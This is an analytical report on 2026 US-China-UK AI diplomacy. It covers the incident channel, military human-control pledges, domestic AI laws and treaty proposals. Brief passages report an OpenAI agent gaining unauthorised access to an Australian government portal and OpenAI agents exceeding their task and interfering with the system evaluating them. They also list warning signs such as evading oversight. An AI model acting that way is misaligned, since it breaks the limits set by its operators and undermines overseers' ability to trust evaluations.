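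The agreement became public on 19 May, when Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI at the ministry's daily press briefing. He said the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date, agenda or list of participants. Officials may not have settled the matter when Wang spoke, or neither side may have thought it important enough to highlight.

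Both governments featured the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and have used it for the relationship as a whole ever since, but they mean different things by it. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the two accounts and concludes that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The American version is based on "fairness and reciprocity". In Wang's version, stability also requires each side to keep competition within proper limits and to respect the other's "right to development".

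That difference affects AI more than most subjects. Under Wang's definition, China can argue that American limits on the chips it may buy are a breach of strategic stability, while under the American definition those limits are a separate matter. The AI dialogue therefore began under a framework that gives Beijing grounds to raise chips whenever the Americans raise safety, much as it did in Geneva.

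### The weeks before the September summit

By September, people inside the industry were publicly pressuring both governments. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Elon Musk, then called for stricter regulation of frontier development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this would require cooperation between the US and China, but also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power.

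Neither government welcomed the idea at first. Trump called fears that AI could end humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" intended to give the US an advantage. Each government thought a slowdown would benefit the other. That left little room for an agreement on limits, but they could still agree to exchange information, because doing so would slow neither of them down.

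On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, mainly to prepare the trade side of Xi's visit. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He compared AI to any other activity that crosses borders, and wanted the two leading AI powers to be less opaque to each other.

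The Chinese account disclosed much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in the headline but only one sentence about it, after three paragraphs mostly about trade, and does not mention a proposal.

The officials who met in Geneva in 2024 had no regular reason to meet again. Bessent and He handle tariffs, so AI is now part of talks that will continue anyway. But those talks also cover rare earths and soybeans, and either government could hold back on AI to gain something in trade. The negotiators would also have to refer questions about how a model behaves to specialists who are not leading the talks.

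### Washington, September

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Trump spent the days around it sending two different messages.

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. Two days later, hours before the talks with Xi, he posted that SI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice.

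The two leaders then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese government's published summary of the meeting. According to the summary, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and insisted that AI stay under human control. He also urged the two countries to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", probably a reference to American technology restrictions. Trump replied, according to the same summary, that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it.

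Trump may well have held both positions. Leaving AI where it is could mean no new regulation, and a government can talk to a rival without regulating anything. But Trump's warmer words come from a Chinese summary, whose drafters had every reason to include the remark that suited them, and the White House had not published its own summary by the following morning. The post shows what Trump wanted an American audience to hear.

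The outcomes are much better supported, because each government published them in its own name. The White House released the American list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
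| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | Established | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |

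The two passages match almost word for word. Officials evidently negotiated the wording together, and each side then inserted its own name for the technology. This makes the September commitments the firmest of the year, in that neither government can easily deny having made them.

The differences are small, though an exchange in October would have satisfied only the American text. Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it the next round, so both governments were counting earlier talks as an exchange, presumably those between Bessent and He in New York.

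Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also described this as agreed. The State Council used "AI" throughout, and the Chinese account of the November summit still does. The word itself matters little, but there is no sign in the Chinese text of the agreement Washington announced.

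The incident channel is the more practical of the two September outcomes, but both governments left it almost entirely undefined. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism, which suggests that a government would have to report certain events. The published texts provide only for a communication channel, which a government could leave unused. Officials may still write rules for when to report.

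In June, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Neither the system nor the victim was Chinese, but a Chinese ministry running similar software might have wanted a warning. The two texts leave it unclear whether Washington should have sent one.

The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, ABC News reported. This work is separate from the AI channel, though an accident involving an autonomous drone would seem to fall under both.

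Analysts were cautiously positive. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. That is a reasonable view of the September texts, because the arrangements, if officials set them up, would not depend on the two presidents liking each other.

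### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they talked for an hour. Three days earlier, Washington had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

Two statements about AI came out of the meeting, both made by the American side in television interviews. In the first, Trump told NBC that the two leaders had discussed SI and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

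No one has defined these guardrails, so neither country can be shown to have ignored them. Trump might have meant the incident channel or testing before release. But he also said on the same day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it, and in September he had described the Justice Department as the American guardrail. Together, these remarks are consistent with guardrails that consist only of existing law.

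The second statement was more detailed. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding about military AI, which he described in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". All three descriptions appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

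These are three different rules. The first forbids a ship's defences from detecting incoming drones and shooting them down without waiting for an order, because the system would be making a military decision with no human involved. The second and third allow this unless shooting down a few drones counts as a major action. If a general approves an air campaign and then leaves software to choose the targets for a month, the general has kept the third rule, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but has broken the first and probably the second.

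All three are broader than the Lima understanding of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. They are also looser, because Bessent spoke of human involvement, whereas Biden and Xi spoke of human "control". Involvement is as ambiguous here as it was in the 2022 nuclear paper.

The Chinese account does not confirm any of this. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the State Council published on its website, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the two countries' "constructive relationship of strategic stability". It includes Trump's statement that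 the US does not support Taiwanese independence, but nothing he said about AI.

Xi's line is compatible with Bessent's account, because keeping AI under human control should include keeping AI weapons under human control. But Xi had said nearly the same thing in September, when nobody announced a military understanding. The two leaders may have discussed military decisions explicitly, and Beijing may have preferred not to publicise a commitment about its armed forces. Or Xi may have repeated a general principle, which the Americans took as agreement to a specific one. Both governments reported the Lima promise in their own accounts. Unless Beijing has confirmed the Shenzhen promise elsewhere, it is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima one, even though it would cover far more.

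There are still reasons to think Bessent was broadly right. China had already accepted the principle for nuclear weapons, and a promise that leaves "major" and "involved" undefined would constrain it very little. Bessent also described the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, and it would be odd to invent one that Beijing could contradict. However, China declined to sign the last two international texts on military AI, which suggests that it is careful about commitments in this area.

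In the same interview, Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He was therefore saying that AI incidents, for which he had proposed a channel, were already happening. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation with Xi's call for human control.

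Both governments had promised to hold another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions it. The round may still have taken place, since officials could have met separately and said little about it, as they did in New York.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami, which opens on 14 December. Trade will limit the time they have for AI. Reuters expected them to deal with the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that trade in farm products was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

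### Britain's access to American models

Britain was not a party to these talks, and its own role depends heavily on Washington. In September, while Bessent was proposing more transparency between the US and China, AISI was waiting for unreleased models that American laboratories were withholding at the White House's request. The Americans reversed course in October.

The 17-day gap was short, but a developer may have a finished model for only a few weeks before releasing it, and an institute that gets the model late has less time to find problems that the developer can still fix. The larger problem is Britain's standing with other countries. Burnham offers Britain as an honest broker with unusual technical expertise, but much of that expertise comes from testing American models before release. AISI can do this only if the companies agree, and the companies evidently listen to the White House.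 Britain therefore cannot promise anyone else that it will see the next model in time.

The reversal suggests that Washington found the arrangement worth keeping. American developers also benefit from it, because AISI gives them free expert testing.

The other part of Britain's approach is to work with "middle powers", a loose term for countries that have influence but no AI industry to rival those of the US and China. Britain can already do this through other countries' AI institutes, which can compare methods and share the work of testing open-weight models. If these countries came to expect the same tests, developers could run one set instead of several. But the group would have little power over a model that a company keeps inside an American or Chinese data centre, unless its members can make access to their markets conditional on testing, as the European Union has begun to do.

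### The Manchester Compact and the G20

Burnham wants to reach the US and China, the two largest AI powers, through the G20, because both are members. He hopes the group will adopt the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency, but the compact does not yet have an agreed text.

The G20 works by consensus, so the US or China can block any sentence it dislikes, and Britain would have to write something that both Trump and Xi could accept. If the leaders did adopt a compact, it would be the first text with real content on AI safety that both countries have endorsed since Bletchley.

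A recent G20 statement shows how narrow that might be. On 2 September 2026, with the US in the chair, the group's innovation ministers issued a statement that emphasised national sovereignty over AI. Governments can respect each other's sovereignty and still voluntarily adopt the same safety tests, but they will find it harder to accept the independent checks on developers that Burnham wants. Any member that dislikes those checks can now cite the ministers' statement.

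Three weeks later, Trump went further in his speech to the UN and rejected any global mechanism of control. If the G20 leaders also agreed in Miami to create no new AI oversight bodies, as Washington wants, Britain would begin its presidency with a new G20 commitment against bodies that a compact might need.

China would probably object to different things. It would have no trouble with the principle of human control over AI, since Xi has insisted on it in language very close to Burnham's. But Beijing prefers to govern AI through the UN, and it would have good reason to ask for the "non-discriminatory business environment" of its own 2024 resolution. The Biden administration accepted that wording, but the Trump administration would be harder to persuade while it is tightening chip controls.

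The remaining options are the few measures that both countries have already accepted somewhere. Both endorsed pre-release testing and incident reporting at the UN in March 2024 and agreed to an incident channel in September 2026. Chen, commenting on the New York talks, thought the notification mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow. A compact that extended the idea to the rest of the G20 would need no new institution and would not restrict what any company builds, so Washington might accept it. It would also help countries such as Australia, which can be harmed by an American or Chinese system but do not have a channel to both governments.

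That would be a respectable result, but it would fall well short of the "line in the sand" in the title of Burnham's announcement. Britain could ask for more by inviting only willing countries to sign, as the hosts did in A Coruña, but then the US, China or both would very likely not sign.

### Other efforts in 2026

Several wider initiatives ran alongside these talks, but none has led the three governments to agree on new commitments. The UN's dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva, is open to all member states, and the UN is the forum China favours. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as reported in Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Trump administration had rejected this kind of framework two months earlier.

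President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies. They signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the US and China did not. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

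The Dumfries House Principles of early December are commitments by companies, so they do not bind any government to test models or share its findings. Google, which had stayed out of the Paris Call, signed them, but all five signatories are American.

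## Why the commitments are not binding rules

None of the three governments has yet made a promise about advanced AI that the other two could hold it to. The Bletchley Declaration, the Lima promise of human control over nuclear use, the incident channel, and the "minimum guardrails" that Trump mentioned after Shenzhen all fall short of that. To be a binding rule that others could check, each would need a legal duty, a clear definition of what it covers, a measurable limit, a way to check compliance, and a consequence for breaking it.

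| Commitment | Legal duty? | Defined object? | Measurable limit? | Way to check? | Consequence for breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Loosely: models as able as "today's" best | No | No | No |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | No | Yes: the decision to use nuclear weapons | Partly: a human decides or does not, but "control" has no definition | No | No |
| Incident channel, 2026 | No | No: nobody has defined an "incident" | No | Partly: each side can see whether the line works | No |
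| "Minimum guardrails", 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

### Where the four fall short

The commitments create no legal duty mainly because the governments gave no sign that they meant to bind themselves. Informality alone would not rule out such a duty, since international law can hold a state even to a spoken promise. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. At Bletchley the governments affirmed, resolved and encouraged. The September texts come closest to a binding commitment, since both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish the incident channel, but they did so in separate summaries of a state visit. The Associated Press described the Chinese summary as a single page, light on details.

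In the text that the UK government published, the Bletchley signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". "Today" was November 2023, so the literal definition now covers a great many models, including some that anyone can download. It covers only a handful if "today" is read as the current date. Nobody is responsible for deciding which reading is right, and it hardly matters, because no duty depends on the answer.

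The nuclear promise has the clearest object of the four. Its weakness is that neither side can see into the other's command system. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers transparency about nuclear weapons hard to achieve in the near term, in an essay published in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Sun also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and proposes that the two countries break the path to a launch into steps, work out what AI could do wrong at each, and agree red lines. This would give the promise a measurable limit, though still no way to check it. (Sun also wants China and the US to bring Britain and France into the principle. Both had promised more than that in 2022.)

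The published texts don't define what the incident channel is meant to report. Before the September summit, economic officials had discussed both sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A duty to warn of something that may happen is different from a duty to report something that has happened, and the published texts contain neither. Either government can check whether the other answers the channel, but if a month passes without a report, it can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the other side chose to say nothing.

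The guardrails fail every test because they consist of one remark in an interview. According to GCSP's commentary, Bessent had described a more specific idea in May, when he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. That idea at least identified which models to restrict and who should be denied them. The AI passages that the two governments published in September do not mention the protocol.

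None of the four commitments carries a formal consequence for a breach. When one party seriously breaches a treaty, the law of treaties lets the other suspend it. Either side can drop a political declaration at any time without giving a reason, so breaching one changes nothing in law. A breach may still damage the relationship, especially between two presidents who meet four times in a year, but only if the other side finds out.

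### What binds developers at home

Governments have more power over companies in their own territory than over each other, and two of the three have used that power to pass rules with penalties.

Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a voluntary testing scheme with up to 30 days of government access to models before release, so a developer that stays out breaks no law. GCSP notes that the order also rejects mandatory "preclearance". A developer in the scheme could therefore presumably release a model that worried the testers. The government would then have to find some other power to stop it, as it did when it applied export controls to Anthropic.

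California has gone further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

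These duties are legally binding, but they are duties to publish and report. California does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model, and each company writes its own framework, as the companies at Seoul did. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. The law's main effect is probably to make the companies' voluntary promises enforceable, since a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it can now be taken to court.

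New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind developers. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that aims to stop states from regulating AI. The order cannot repeal either law, but Congress can override both. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set a federal compute threshold for the most powerful systems.

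Since August 2023, companies in China have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Officials can order a company to stop providing a service that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a mark that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data.

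However, the filing system mainly covers what a chatbot says. The standard behind it lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that threatens the state or offends "core socialist values". A company has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking into power stations. Labels help against fabricated videos, but they do not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. China has guidance aimed at the larger dangers, including the TC260 tier near 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is not a condition of filing. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a laboratory uses only to build its successor.

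Britain has no equivalent law. Ordinary law on data protection and online safety applies to AI companies, but AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) found that by March 2026 the government had concentrated on attracting American investment instead. The paper recommends giving bodies like AISI a formal mandate to respond to an AI crisis and setting in advance the conditions that would trigger that mandate.

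Of the three countries, only China requires a check before release, and most of what it checks for has little to do with catastrophic risk. The planned American scheme targets one catastrophic risk, cyberattacks, but developers can decline to join. British testers look for several such risks but cannot compel developers to cooperate.

### Could matching national rules replace a treaty?

GCSP's commentary argues that the three governments, and others, could make their domestic rules compatible instead of negotiating a treaty. It draws on a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a compact limited to the four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Each country would regulate its own companies, but all would share a threshold for which models are covered, an expectation of tests before release, and a rule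 for reporting incidents. The commentary points out that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical measures.

The three countries' approaches do overlap. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, TC260's tier starts near that level, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would set a comparable threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group suggests combining a band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP with evidence that the model is well beyond earlier ones, and reviewing the criteria regularly as algorithms improve. All three countries accept testing before release. California already requires incident reports, New York soon will, and Chinese frameworks call for them.

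But the commentary counts statutes, draft bills, technical standards and one laboratory's internal policy as signs of the same convergence. These overlap in subject and differ greatly in force. If the rules were to do the work of a treaty, officials would have to align at least the following:

- **Which models count.** California includes later fine-tuning in its total. A country that counted only the original training run could leave out a model that California includes, even with an identical threshold.
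- **What the tests look for.** A Chinese content test and an American cyber test have almost nothing in common, and Britain has no required test at all.
- **What a bad result means.** None of the three has a rule that a model with a given dangerous ability must stay unreleased.
- **What an incident is, and how fast to report it.** The commentary suggests 72 hours and a list that includes stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and deception that gets round safety measures.

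If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an American frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft would be a critical incident on the commentary's list, and the company would have to report it within three days. SB 53 counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so the company might not have to report it under that law. Both governments could still say in good faith that they require reports of serious incidents.

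Even if two countries' rules matched perfectly, each government could read the other's statute but couldn't see whether officials enforced it against a favoured national company, and it would have no right to complain if they stopped. Companies report to their own country's regulator. California keeps individual incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Matching rules could therefore replace a treaty where each country would want the rule whatever the other did, which is plausible for keeping pathogen designs out of chatbots. But they are a poor substitute where obeying the rule means falling behind a rival.

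However, domestic reporting duties with a shared definition of an incident would give governments information to exchange through the incident channel. A government can pass on only what it knows, and the US government currently has no general right to hear about incidents from American developers.

### What declarations are good for

Declarations are quicker to agree than treaties. The Bletchley text came out on the first day of the summit, whereas an American treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Declarations are also easier to revise, which matters because a threshold fixed by treaty in 2023 might already cover the wrong models. They can also serve as a basis for later law.

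Nuclear accident reporting is the best precedent for turning voluntary commitments into binding rules. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on what states should report after a release of radioactive material that might cross a border. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after monitors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which made reporting a legal duty. Negotiators worked quickly partly because experts had already settled what a report should contain.

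Wilkinson and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Chernobyl and other disasters. They think the US and China will not accept enforceable limits at present, and want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties with agreed red lines now, ready for the aftermath of an AI crisis. The precedent supports their proposal, although the guidelines did not protect the people exposed to the fallout. The guidelines helped lawyers afterwards because they were specific. If an AI accident happened tomorrow, negotiators could take a few phrases from Bletchley and the outline of a channel from the September texts, but "minimum guardrails" would be too vague to use.

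The case against declarations is that governments can ignore them without penalty, and that they can make a problem look solved. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Xi made a similar commitment to Britain a month later. The promise was fairly clear about what it ruled out, but there was no agreed way to check compliance. The security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement, so the promise can't have caused all of it. In December 2018 the US charged two Chinese nationals, who were in China and out of its reach, with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. The British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the accusation.

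The promise was still useful because it gave Britain and the US a standard they could accuse China of breaking. But Obama's officials had been preparing sanctions over the hacking before Xi's visit, and they held off after the promise. False reassurance does harm when a government accepts a promise and drops the threat that produced it. Wilkinson and colleagues complain more broadly that recent laws and voluntary codes risk documenting the deadlock over AI "instead of shaping it".

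On balance, the precedents suggest that declarations are more useful when they name something specific, and that they help more in preparing for later measures than in providing protection themselves. The incident channel could help with that preparation if officials define what counts as an incident. The Bletchley Declaration has already served most of its purpose by getting all three governments to acknowledge the danger in writing.

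### Two agreements that would bind

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, has set out what a strict treaty might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues (November 2025), describes a treaty under which the US and China would lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable AI until it can proceed safely. People could keep using existing models.

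Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, proposes a narrower idea in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026). Governments would agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps in development must slow or pause when those signs appear, instead of negotiating how fast AI should move. The comparison with MIRI's proposal is uneven because hers is an outline in a magazine and MIRI's is a draft with articles.

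| | MIRI's draft | Wagman's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Banned from the start | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Nothing |
| Must be declared and monitored | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Not specified |
| Research | Ban on work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | No ban, though specified steps may have to pause |
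| What triggers a pause | None needed | Agreed signs that dangerous abilities are approaching faster than safeguards |
| If a party cheats | Escalating measures, from sanctions up to force | Cheating should be "sufficiently costly"; the means are left open |

MIRI's compute thresholds are very low by current standards. Its ceiling is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's law starts to apply, so it would forbid every training run that California supervises. It would also have forbidden the training of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

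The limit on cluster size is tied to the limit on training. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the maximum for an H100, would take about 32 years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen of them would take two years, so anyone who stayed just below the size at which a cluster must be declared would need at least that long to reach the limit in secret. That calculation fails if someone finds a much more efficient way to train, so the draft also restricts research. The research ban is the hardest part to defend. It would make some ideas illegal to pursue and would probably face a constitutional challenge in the US. It would also be difficult to check, because an algorithm can be short enough to write in a notebook.

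The draft meets all five tests that the existing commitments fail, but finding countries to sign it would be difficult. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the US has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential weights and training. MIRI would reply that governments will want such a treaty once they believe the danger is as great as MIRI does. That is probably true, but it means governments must first be persuaded of the danger.

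Wagman asks for much less. She wants to avoid AI abilities that neither government has any use for in uncontrolled form: copying itself without permission, speeding up the creation of its successors, evading oversight, and enabling biological or cyber catastrophe. The warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power.

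Only the last of these is easy to measure. Wagman gives no numbers for any of them, but the Strategic Foresight Group's range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP could serve as a threshold for the last. The others require judgement, and some of the signs may already be present. Wagman mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. According to AISI, OpenAI's research agents already do work that the company values at twice its researchers' pay. If a threshold had already been crossed when an agreement was signed, the agreement would require an immediate pause, so governments would be tempted to set each threshold just above whatever their own companies had reached.

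The outline also leaves open who would penalize cheating. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its recommendations are not a treaty, but countries that do badly in its reviews go on a public list, and foreign banks become wary of dealing with them. An AI agreement might likewise penalize countries that have no legal duty to comply. But the list works because the countries behind it control markets that everyone else needs. In advanced AI, the US and China hold that position, and no third party could easily put either of them on a list.

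## How rivalry limits what can be agreed

The US and China have been penalising each other over AI since October 2022, though no outside body could easily penalise either of them. Both restrict exports, and the US has also imposed sanctions and made accusations of theft. Each government now judges the other's safety proposals partly by how they would affect its own companies.

### Chips, minerals and supply chains

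The US began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips a year before the Bletchley summit, and tightened the rules in late 2023. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim as limiting Beijing's ability to buy or make certain chips "critical for military advantage". The US would probably have imposed these controls even if nobody had worried about losing control of AI.

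The United States has loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports several times. Since November 2023, sellers have needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the company operates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The Biden administration added a wider set of rules in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce some of them.

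In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, cap shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped for use in the US. They also require an independent laboratory to examine every shipment, and the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. But Beijing told customs agents to refuse the chips and companies to hold their orders, as Khalid (2026) recounts in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*. Khalid concludes that China no longer needed them.

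That conclusion is too strong, because a government can refuse chips that its companies still want. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months or so to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

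Washington next restricted China's access to computing abroad. A Chinese company that can't import a chip can rent one over the internet, for instance in a Malaysian data centre. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that a rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. The rule also requires extra licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop smuggling.

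Trump left for Asia that same day to meet Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry also appealed to the consensus between the presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to its statement in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The presidents still met and discussed AI, but the disputes gave Beijing a complaint to raise at every meeting.

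China has its own export controls. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and chipmaking equipment, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced that some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths would also need licences. Officials would decide case by case on applications for material to be used in the most advanced chips or in AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, China suspended the October measures for a year, and the US suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The exchange gave both governments a reason to keep some controls in reserve to trade.

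Beijing had restricted some exports of AI itself even earlier. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users. Trump was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, which relies on such an algorithm. ByteDance would now need Beijing's permission to include the algorithm in a sale. The commerce ministry said one aim was to protect national economic security, although Beijing often accuses Washington of using security as a pretext for trade restrictions.

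The US is also organising its partners. On 15 November, the day before the chip rule, it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten governments promised to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI from theft, disruption and "hostile control", and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They also want to address economic coercion and "non-market policies", a phrase Western governments commonly use for Chinese subsidies.

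Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the group an "exclusive small circle". Membership offers limited protection from Washington. Singapore was on the list of countries with a high risk of chip diversion the day after it signed the declaration.

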